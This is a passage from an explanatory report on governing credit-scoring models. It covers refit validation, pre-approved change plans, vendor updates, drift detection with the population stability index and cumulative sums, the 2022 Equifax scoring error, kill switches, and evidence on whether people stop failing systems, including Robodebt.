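Validation can be short because the design is the same, but the validator should look closely at the applicants whose result changes. The validator can use repayment records to check whether the new version is right to refuse applicants whom version 3.2 accepted, but nobody knows whether those whom version 3.2 refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. The validator should also check the new data for past faults. If the data include three weeks of wrong dates like those at Equifax, the refit will build that error into the weights.

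#### A new feature

Suppose the developers want to add the number of times an applicant was overdrawn in the past six months. Someone has to check whether the lender may lawfully use this information, whether it stands in for something like age or nationality, and what the model does when it is missing. The applicant also needs an accurate reason if the new feature leads to a refusal. The lender should treat this change more strictly than the EBA would, because most of these questions concern the applicant, and the capital thresholds don't measure effects on applicants.

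#### An extension to small businesses

This change would affect only the approved scope. The model stays the same, so the digests match and a replay finds no differences. But this may be the riskiest of the four changes, because the weights were fitted to data on people who borrowed for themselves, and a shop's income behaves differently from a salary.

European supervisors require a bank to get permission to extend a model to new borrowers unless it can prove that its data represent them. Under the revision, a bank would also need permission if the risk-weighted exposure of the added loans were at least 15% of what the model already covered. If the example lender has no records of small businesses, its validator has nothing to test the model on. Underwriters could decide these applications at first while version 3.2 scores them in shadow mode. The committee could consider approval once enough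 of the loans have had time to succeed or fail.

### Changes agreed in advance

When the committee sets a range for the cut-off, it approves any change within that range in advance. European AI law and American medical device law both include more general versions of this idea.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system enters use. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

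For credit scoring, the provider makes this assessment itself, without an outside body. A lender that builds its own model therefore both writes the list of planned changes and later decides whether a change is on it. An entry such as "periodic improvements" could cover almost anything, although the lender would still have to show the authorities that the system complies. A lender that substantially modifies a model it bought takes on the provider's duties.

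Under a US law passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. If the same rule applied to lending, a plan could not turn a personal loan model into a business loan model.

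The example lender could write a similar plan for monthly refits of version 3.2 and have its validator review it as the FDA would:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| What may change | Weights on the existing features |
| What must stay the same | Features, formula, data sources, cut-off, policy rules and approved scope |
| Data | Loans from the last five years, without periods of known faults |
| Accuracy | Ranks past borrowers at least as well as the current version |
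| Decisions | At most 2% differ from the current version, and at most 5% from the last version the committee approved |
| Fairness | No age group's refusal rate rises by more than one percentage point |
| If a test fails | The current version stays in use, and the validator investigates |
| End of the plan | 30 June 2027 |

The 5% limit prevents the gradual replacement described at the start. Without it, updates to the weights could change almost 2% of decisions every month for a year with no new approval.

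#### Models that retrain themselves

A plan like this can work for automatic retraining on a schedule. Each month, a program produces new weights, runs the tests and, if they pass, signs the new version under the authority of the committee's plan. The servers accept it like any other signed version. The signing program needs protection, since anyone who controls it can approve a model. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India likewise asks firms whose models update automatically to define what may change and to monitor it more closely.

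The AI Act's exemption and change control plans work much less well for a model that adjusts itself after every case. If it handled 12,000 cases a day, it would go through as many versions. A computer could test each version, but no human validator could keep up with the results, and there would be little time to catch an attacker who fed the model false applications.

Credit models also gain little from such speed. Under the main European test, a borrower defaults when a payment is more than 90 days late. If the first payment is due after a month, a loan granted today can't count as a default on that test for about four months. Retraining every night would mostly add the same delayed data in smaller batches. The delay also limits the tests in the plan, which can measure how a refit changes today's decisions but not yet whether the new decisions are right.

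### Updates that a vendor makes

A vendor that hosts a model can change it without any action by the lender. The best documented case in credit is again Equifax, where a change in feature code made many scores wrong while lenders kept requesting them under the same names. Nobody meant to change the scores, so a rule requiring vendors to announce updates would not have helped.

There is more evidence about hosted language models, which a lender might use to read payslips. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the model was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised an earlier form of this test, which used only prime numbers, because it couldn't distinguish a loss of ability from a new tendency to answer "no". A new tendency can disrupt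 a lender just as much, because the lender's software may depend on the model's old behaviour.

A model's answers can change even if its version name stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks, although it had not set out to change the models themselves. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour.

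These cases show that hosted models can change in ways that matter, but not how often hosted credit scores do. The lender could use the nightly rescoring test described earlier to measure how often its own vendors' scores change.

The lender can't see what the vendor did, so if the scores change, it has to classify the update by its effects. It can apply European supervisors' rule for doubtful cases, which puts an unexplained change in the highest class. The lender would then use its fallback, or limit the vendor's score to small loans, until it had an explanation and its validator had checked the new results. For planned updates, the contract should require notice and a period in which both versions are available, so the lender can compare them on live applications before switching.

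### When releases come faster than approvals

In an opinion article for the Financial Express, Gupta and Manjunath, of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, argue that approvals can't keep up with vendors. They say the most advanced AI models change every few months, while compliance takes several quarters and has to start again with each update. They fear that Indian firms will stay a generation or two behind, or produce paperwork that nobody can assess.

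If an approval took nine months and the vendor released a new model every four, a lender that abandoned each review when the next release appeared would never approve anything. If the lender finished each review and then started on the newest release, it would always have an approved model after the first review. That model would be between 9 and 22 months old, because a release can be up to 4 months old when its review starts, the review takes 9 months, and the model then stays in use for another 9 months while the next one is reviewed. That age is not unusual for a scorecard, but it is more of a problem for a hosted language model, because the vendor may withdraw the old release before the lender has approved another.

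Gupta and Manjunath give no measurements of how long reviews take, and their main example is a customer service chatbot rather than a model that makes lending decisions. The European evidence of slow approvals is better, but it concerns permission from an outside supervisor that handles requests from many banks, and a lender's own committee doesn't have that queue.

They suggest supervised trials, lighter rules for low-risk uses, and a national facility where scarce experts would validate a model once for many institutions. Shared testing could establish how well a new release reads payslips in general. Each lender would still have to test the release with its own forms and rules, but this testing need not take nine months if the approved use is narrow. If the example lender uses a language model only to copy the monthly income from a payslip, it can run each new release on 2,000 payslips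 that staff have already read by hand and have the results the same day.

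## Can a failing model be noticed in time?

A kill switch only helps once somebody suspects a fault, and a failing credit model is hard to spot. Managers at Knight Capital could watch an unwanted position grow within minutes, but when version 3.2 produces a wrong score, nothing crashes and the applicant gets an ordinary-looking answer. If the model wrongly grants a loan, the lender loses nothing until the borrower stops paying.

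Noticing a failing model can take a long time. Default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. In their example, a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% should expect five defaults, but it can't compare that number with the outcome until the year is over. The example lender decides about 4.4 million applications in a year.

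Repayment records don't show wrong refusals, so a model could reject good applicants for years while the loans it granted performed well. To detect this, the lender would have to lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and accept some losses.

### Where each kind of failure shows first

The lender can notice many failures sooner if it looks for each in the right place:

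| What goes wrong | Earliest sign | How soon the example lender could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | Test applications with known answers get different scores | Minutes after a release |
| Change in applicants | The share of applicants in each score band moves | A day to a few weeks |
| Weakening prediction | More borrowers than expected miss their first payment | About five weeks |
| Unequal treatment of a group | The group's refusal rate rises while the others stay level | Hours for a large group, a day or more for a small one |

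Software errors often start with a release, so a release is the best time to run the test applications. A change in who applies may not be a fault. An advertisement that attracts younger people changes the mix of applicants, but the model may score them well. Du Pisanie and colleagues distinguish this kind of change from a change in how the data measure people. Suppose a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit file for its marketing. A scorecard that treats more than two recent enquiries as a bad sign will now rate many people as riskier, although their risk has not changed. The same statistics move in both cases, so somebody has to investigate the cause.

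A model predicts less accurately when the same features no longer go with the same risk, for example because layoffs have made long-serving employees as likely to default as new ones. Missed first payments give an early hint of this. The example lender grants about 8,400 loans a day. Suppose 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, or 84 from each day's loans, and the share rises to 1.3%, or 109. Chance alone typically moves the daily number by about 9, so two days of loans would be enough to show the rise. But the first payment is due a month after the loan, and recording who missed it takes a few more days. The model will decide about 420,000 applications in that time.

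An overall refusal rate can conceal unequal treatment. It may stay at 30% while the rate for applicants over 60 climbs to 45%. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and the lender gets only five applications an hour from it, a rise of that size takes about a day to distinguish from chance. The lender can compare refusal rates by age, which it knows, but not by ethnicity or health if it doesn't collect those data. When it finds a rise, it still has to work out whether the group's finances have changed or the model is treating the group wrongly.

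### The population stability index

To measure a change in applicants, lenders commonly use the *population stability index*. They divide scores, or the values of one feature, into bands. They compare the share of applicants now in each band with the share when they built the model, and add up the results:

index = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender chose four bands for version 3.2 that each held a quarter of applicants, and the shares have since moved:

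| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln(0.6) = 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln(1.4) = 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |

By custom, an index below 0.1 means little change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher one counts as a substantial shift. The example falls just inside the middle range. These cut-offs are rules of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues consider hard to justify statistically. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which compared each year's lending data with those of 2015, used a cut-off of 0.25, while many firms use 0.2.

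No single cut-off suits everyone, partly because the index depends on the number of bands and applicants. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly one less than the number of bands, divided by the number of applicants. For four bands and a day's 12,000 applications, that is 0.00025. For ten bands and 60 self-employed applicants, it is 0.15, so an alarm set at 0.1 would often go off when nothing had changed.

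The lender could instead draw thousands of random samples from the old shares and find the index that only 5% of them exceed by chance. With large samples, this test has the opposite problem, because almost any real change, however trivial, will push the index above that level.

The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become safer or riskier. In the example, they have moved towards the safer bands, but the index would still be 0.105 if they had moved just as far towards the riskier ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues add that shifts in two features can cancel out in the average predicted risk, so the lender should calculate the index for each feature as well as for the final score.

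### When the applicants look the same

The index cannot detect a change if applicants look the same but have become more likely to default. Solozobov (2026) showed this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, an American lending platform. He artificially altered the data and ran four monitors that don't use repayment outcomes. The index for the applicants' features rose by up to 1.84 when he changed those features, but none of the monitors' readings changed when he altered only the link between features and default.

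That zero follows from the design, since nothing the monitors measure had changed. It is still a useful warning for a lender whose monitors show no problem. Solozobov measured how strongly the monitors reacted but not how many days a lender would have waited for an alarm.

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence, without waiting for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this estimate is valid only while the model's probabilities are right, and they become wrong when the link between features and default changes. If version 3.2 gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, the method predicts 50 defaults, even if the true chance has risen to 8%.

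Once outcomes arrive, the lender needs to check the model against them in more than one way. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) separates a model's ability to rank applicants from the accuracy of its probabilities. Suppose everyone's chance of default doubles. The safest applicants are still the safest, so a test of ranking shows no problem. But the cut-off that used to exclude anyone above 6% now lets in people with a 12% chance of default.

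*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured detection delay in simulated mental-health data. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor gave a reliable warning without outcomes. When outcomes were available at once, an alarm that used them went off soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With a one-month delay, it never went off, but the whole simulation lasted only about 34 days, which left hardly any time after the first outcomes arrived. The result shows that late outcomes postpone the alarm, but not that the alarm would never have gone off in a longer run. How long such alarms take at a working lender is still unknown.

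### Adding up small deviations

A lender that compares each hour with a fixed limit will miss a small, lasting change. A *cumulative sum* is a test that adds up deviations until they become too large to ignore. The example lender normally refuses 150 applicants an hour. It could update the sum every hour like this:

new sum = previous sum + refusals this hour − 155, or zero if the result is negative

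The extra 5 is slack that lets ordinary ups and downs cancel out. Suppose there are 161, 158, 149, 166, 170 and 168 refusals in six successive hours. Chance alone typically moves the hourly number by about 10, so no single hour stands out. But the running sum goes 6, 9, 3, 14, 29, 42, and an alarm set at 40 goes off in the sixth hour.

The lender has to choose that level, and a quick alarm means more false ones:

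| Alarm when the sum exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise from 150 to 160 refusals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 days | 8 hours |
| 50 | 31 days | 10 hours |
| 80 | 18 months | 16 hours |

Doubling the level from 40 to 80 doubles the delay but makes false alarms almost 50 times rarer. These figures come from a standard approximation that assumes refusals vary only by chance, but refusals also vary with the time of day, paydays and advertising. The lender should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and expect more false alarms than the table shows.

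A large fault is much easier to notice. If refusals double to 300 an hour, the sum rises by 145 in the first hour and sets off an alarm at any of these levels. But a fault that adds fewer than 5 refusals an hour will rarely set off the alarm, even though it could turn away more than 100 people a day.

False alarms increase with the number of monitors. If the lender keeps 50 such sums, for different products, countries and age groups, and each gives a false alarm once a month, staff will have to handle more than one a day.

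### What lenders could see of the Equifax error

The stuck date at Equifax in 2022 would have been hard to notice with any of these statistics. The fault lasted from 17 March until 8 April according to the CFPB, or until 6 April according to Equifax's *Credit Scores*. At the example lender, the model would make 500 × 24 × 21 = 252,000 decisions during a fault that went unnoticed for three weeks. Switching the model off five minutes faster would prevent about 42 of them.

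Equifax says it "found and fixed" the error, but it is not clear how the company discovered it, and the CFPB's order doesn't explain. In August 2022, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2022) asked Equifax when it had discovered the error. The date matters because a prompt stop or warning to lenders could have limited the harm from that day on. At the example lender, each day between discovery and repair would mean another 12,000 decisions.

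Lenders learned of the error well after the repair. *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (National Mortgage Professional, 27 May 2022) cites an unnamed credit industry source who said Equifax had first notified lenders a week earlier. That was about six weeks after the repair and nine weeks after the fault began. Meanwhile, people whom lenders had wrongly refused had no reason to ask for a new decision.

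Few scores changed enough to attract attention. According to the same source, about 88% of the mortgage scores were unaffected and fewer than 1% changed by more than 20 points. Errors in opposite directions may also have partly cancelled out in a lender's averages. Even so, a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2022) quotes a press report that the errors were big enough to change interest rates or lead to refusals. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that around 300,000 people's scores were off by at least 25 points, while the CFPB counted 139,000 whose scores fell by that much. The larger number may include people whose scores went up.

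Suppose 12% of the example lender's applicants had lost 8 points each. If scores are spread evenly across four 60-point bands, 0.4% of applicants would drop out of the top band and 0.4% would drop into the bottom one. The population stability index would be about 0.0001, less than chance alone produces in a day.

The cumulative sum would probably miss it too. About 4% of applicants score up to 10 points above the cut-off, so an 8-point drop would cause about two extra refusals an hour, well within the slack. Over three weeks, the lender would wrongly refuse almost 1,000 people without either test raising an alarm.

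A simpler check could have caught the error on the first day. According to National Mortgage Professional, the wrong features included the age of a person's oldest credit account. Equifax says the underlying credit reports were correct. A lender that bought both the reports and the features could have calculated the account's age from the opening date in the report and compared it with the feature. A single affected applicant would have shown a mismatch. A lender can test which of its own alarms would work by replaying last month's applications through a copy of the system with a planted fault, such as a stuck date, and timing how long each alarm takes to go off.

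The CFPB's order similarly requires Equifax to review any planned change that could materially affect consumers' files or reports, and to monitor the results of every change after release. The order also describes a second coding error from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. While removing the duplicates, Equifax found 10,000 more that its systems had created since January 2020. Some of these had apparently gone unnoticed for more than two years.

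Equifax agreed to pay a 15 million dollar penalty under the order without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty covers every violation in the order, most of which concern how Equifax handled disputes, so it doesn't show how much was for the scoring error. The company also agreed to pay New York 725,000 dollars, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, and it reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers for compensating their customers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* reports a 470,000 dollar penalty in that state.

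Four years later, in August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay a much larger sum, 100 million dollars, to settle a class action on behalf of around 4 million people, according to AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). That is about 25 dollars a person before legal fees, though only those who claim will receive anything. Equifax denies liability. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports that a judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August and will hold the final hearing on 22 January 2027.

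### Who or what should respond to an alarm

An alarm can call a person, cut the maximum loan or stop the model. Suppose it calls the person on duty at 3 a.m., and they take 5 minutes to answer, 15 to decide and 6 to stop the model, a total of 26 minutes. In the invented example, 40% of applicants ask for 3,000 euros or less.

| Automatic response | Decisions by version 3.2 if a person stops it after 26 minutes | Decisions if nobody answers until 8 a.m. | Cost of a false alarm |
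|---|---|---|---|
| Call the person on duty | 217 | 2,500 | Twenty minutes of that person's time |
| Cut the maximum loan to 3,000 euros | 87 | 1,000 | 300 applications an hour go to the fallback |
| Stop the model | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 500 applications an hour go to the fallback |

The main argument for an automatic stop is that it works when nobody is awake or willing to decide. It suits signs of failure that almost never occur by chance. For example, the software could stop the model after 20 identical scores in a row, which would catch a fault like the one at Cloudflare that gave every request a score of zero. At 500 applications an hour, the stop would come in less than two and a half minutes.

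For most other signs, the lender should weigh the cost of the fault against the cost of stopping the model. At 100 euros each, ten extra refusals an hour cost it 1,000 euros, while putting everyone in a queue costs 2,500. Stopping the model completely would be the wrong response to such a small rise, even if the fault were certain, so the alarm should go to a person.

A sudden doubling of refusals costs 15,000 euros an hour. If the lender has logged six such jumps in a year and two came from faults, the next one has a one in three chance of being a fault. That is well above the one in six chance that justifies stopping the model when the only fallback is a queue.

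Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, executives at the software company Think360.ai, warn in an opinion article for the Hindustan Times against making the decision on one bad metric. They would look for several signs together, such as unexplained refusals, a shift in scores and more disagreement between experienced underwriters and the model. As the evidence grew, the lender would move from closer monitoring to tighter cut-offs, lower loan limits and finally suspension. They offer no data on how well this works. Most of those signs would have been faint at Equifax, and a single feature with an impossible date should be enough to act on without waiting for others.

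Combined alarms can also fail by going off constantly. Solozobov merged his four monitors into one severity score, which rose in steps as more of them reacted. But ordinary change over the 11 years pushed the score to its maximum in later periods, even without an artificial fault. A kill switch controlled by that score would have shut off the lender's model because of normal ageing. Updating the baseline every month would prevent this, but it would also hide a slow decline. The lender can keep two baselines, last month's to detect sudden faults and the one from the last full approval to detect gradual ones.

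Someone could also trigger an automatic stop on purpose. A hundred bogus applications in one hour, each with an income too low to pass, would add 100 refusals and push the cumulative sum above even the highest level in the table. A competitor might do this to disrupt the lender. A fraudster might do it to make the lender fall back on the simple scorecard, particularly if that scorecard favours long-standing customers and the fraudster has stolen some of their logins.

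The lender can make this harder by counting only applicants whose identity it has verified and requiring a second sign that applicants can't influence, such as a failed test application. If the second sign is missing, the software can lower the maximum loan and call the person on duty.

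## Do the people in charge stop models when they should?

An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it can stop the model, knows they are allowed to, and acts promptly. A lender can have a working switch and still fail because staff are unsure of their authority or wait too long. Most of what is known about switches and who may use them comes from surveys. Whether people act in time is harder to find out, and the best evidence comes from experiments on related tasks and from one very large public failure.

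### What bankers and auditors report

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) draws on a survey of 230 people who work in US banking. When asked where their institution was least prepared for an AI incident, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

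The survey doesn't support that headline, because respondents were naming their weakest area. Someone whose bank has a well-tested switch could still choose kill switches if the bank handles everything else even better, while someone whose bank has no switch could choose regulatory reporting because that is in a worse state. The answers could have been the same whether every bank had a switch or none did. They also count people rather than banks, so two colleagues from one bank would count twice.

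The company's own press release makes a similar mistake, describing the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Duffus and May, who work there, later correctly reported that these protocols were one of the two areas where respondents felt least prepared. The company sells compliance products, so it gains when banks worry about such gaps, though that doesn't make the answers false.

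In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked 681 professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour. When asked who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm, 20% did not know. A board can be accountable for a model even when nobody on duty is authorised to stop it, and the published results don't cover who has that authority.

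The worldwide results are similar. Among more than 3,400 respondents, ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt a system, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. Most of those who gave a time were therefore confident, but the survey did not test their estimates. A respondent who says "half an hour" may be leaving out the time it takes somebody to decide. An auditor who answers "don't know" may have a colleague in engineering who does know. The question was also about security incidents, which are easier to recognise as emergencies than a model that refuses too many people.

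According to ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents say their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. This answer is more useful than others because it concerns a fact that an outsider could check. ISACA sells training and credentials in this field, and most of its respondents probably don't work for lenders, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Still, people seldom have a reason to understate how prepared their employer is.

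### Ten trading firms under review

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked ten firms that trade by algorithm with their own money for documents, and questioned the people who wrote them. It was checking the firms' compliance with the British version of the regulation that requires trading firms to have a kill function, and published the results in *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

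All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in how responsibility was assigned. Some firms had not clearly defined or written down who owned the controls, and some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm. Some compliance staff also had a weak understanding of the controls. Compliance staff must be able to reach the kill function, and someone who doesn't understand an algorithm will hesitate to halt it.

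The firms' testing was also uneven. Some chose periods of market stress for their simulations and updated them after each new shock, while others tested only a narrow range of conditions or had no written procedure. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The regulator had two of the ten firms formally attest to making the necessary progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

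The published review has no finding on whether anyone could stop an algorithm quickly, or had ever needed to. The firms it covers are specialists that have been subject to a detailed rule for years. A lender whose supervisor sets no standard for kill switches has had less reason to decide who is responsible for its own.

### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

The experiments closest to lending come from the European Commission's research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions. Some saw recommendations from a model that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, so their review did not prevent the discrimination.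 In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Training does not fully protect people from a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

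People also overrule a model less often when disagreeing takes more work. Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested image labels. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A lender that makes underwriters write a page of reasons for every override, and none for agreeing, should therefore expect fewer overrides. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

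None of these experiments let participants shut off the whole system. Participants judged cases one at a time, while a person with the authority to stop a model looks at totals and trends. The results are therefore better evidence about the reliability of case reviews than about whether a manager would stop a model.

Even reviewers who miss most errors can help that manager if somebody counts how often they overturn the model. Suppose the example lender's underwriters check 1,000 of version 3.2's refusals a day and normally overturn 20. A fault then makes another 200 of each day's refusals wrong, and the underwriters notice only a quarter of these errors. They miss 150, but they overturn 70 refusals a day instead of 20. Chance alone would typically move the number by four or five, so the manager could see on the first day that something had changed.

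### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion from earlier research of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. He also argues that requiring such oversight anyway makes a flawed system look safe, which lets an agency adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise have defended and shifts the blame for errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

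Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

Some replies to Green accept much of his evidence. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work if overseers have the power to change the outcome, enough insight into the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes show which conditions were missing. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes checks on them such as limited terms and collective decisions. Collective decisions would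 suit restarting a model better than stopping it, because a stop has to be quick.

Green's second step applies to kill switches too, although his evidence is mainly about people who review individual decisions. A committee that hesitates to approve version 3.2 for small businesses may give way once somebody points out that the duty manager can always turn it off. If that manager can't see how small businesses fare, the switch has made a bad approval more likely. The committee could guard against this by ignoring the switch when it decides whether the model is fit for use, or by giving it weight only when drills have shown that it works.

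#### Officials' doubts in 2026

Financial officials have reached part of Green's conclusion for practical reasons. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, in place of the FSB. The officials wanted firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which the AI is used, as firms would have done before they introduced it.

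Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point about AI agents the following month in her speech *Agents of change*. She called a human in the loop for every action "unlikely to be realistic". Firms had already questioned the idea at meetings with the central bank, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

Scoring models are simpler than either technology, but a lender that decides 12,000 applications a day has the same problem with volume. The officials' alternative also works well with a stop authority, since a person responsible for the whole process needs a way to halt it.

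The FSB still recommends human oversight. Its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists kill switches as a common form of oversight. It calls oversight meaningful when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggests that firms track overrides and look into staff who approve everything. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published in October, asks for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

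Most rules for lenders focus more on people's ability and authority to stop a model than on their incentive to do so. Yet Wolters Kluwer reports that 27% of respondents to the banking survey named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework.

### Robodebt

The people in charge of Australia's Robodebt scheme had the authority and good reasons to stop it, but didn't want to. From 2015, the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. In its 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "neither fair nor legal".

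The error came from averaging income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals, so the system divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income. The system would record 1,000 dollars of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits, and the person would be asked to repay money unless they could prove the record wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

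Warnings came early and from several directions:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal went ahead and told ministers that no new law was needed |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of her department about wrong debts | The scheme continued |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed the method |
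| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found the method unlawful | Officials left the advice as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised that it was unlawful | In November, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone |

The government carried on for 32 months after Carney's ruling and 15 months after the draft advice. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

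Ministers and senior officials could have suspended Robodebt at any time, so a better switch would not have helped. They also had the information to do so, although it did not always reach the people who needed it. Robodebt was a budget measure, and suspending it would have meant giving up savings the government had already counted and admitting that earlier debts were wrong. Each month added more debts and made the admission harder.

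A private lender loses money when its model wrongly refuses good customers, whereas the Australian government gained from the debts it wrongly claimed until it had to repay the money. The closest parallel at a lender is an error that brings in money, such as a pricing fault that overcharges some borrowers. Nobody at the lender will feel the harm, and the borrowers may not know they are being overcharged.

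### When stopping is bad for the person who does it

With a queue as the fallback, the example lender gains from stopping version 3.2 when the chance of a fault is above one in six. The duty manager may see it differently. Suppose that failing to stop a faulty model would cost the manager 5,000 euros in lost bonus and prospects, but that only one such failure in five is ever traced to them. The expected penalty for waiting is then 1,000 euros if the model is faulty. The manager's own threshold depends on what a stop would cost them:

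| Cost of a stop to the manager | Manager gains from stopping if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 euros in commission, whether or not there is a fault | No level, even certainty |
| 1,000 euros, only if the stop proves unnecessary | 1 in 2 |
| 200 euros, only if the stop proves unnecessary | 1 in 6 |
| Nothing | Any suspicion at all |

Few managers do this calculation in the middle of the night, but most know which mistake their employer punishes. In the earlier case, two of the last six jumps in refusals came from faults, so the next jump has a one in three chance of coming from one. A manager in the second row of the table would wait, which would cost the lender an average of 5,000 euros an hour, twice as much as stopping.

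The last row shows a limit to protecting people who stop a model. If the manager faced no consequences for an unnecessary stop, not even an awkward conversation, they might stop the model more often than the lender would want. This danger is smaller than the one in the first row, because the lender would soon notice too many stops and could raise them with the manager.

#### Stop criteria agreed beforehand

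Written criteria speed up the decision and make a stop easier to defend, because the manager can point to a rule that others signed.

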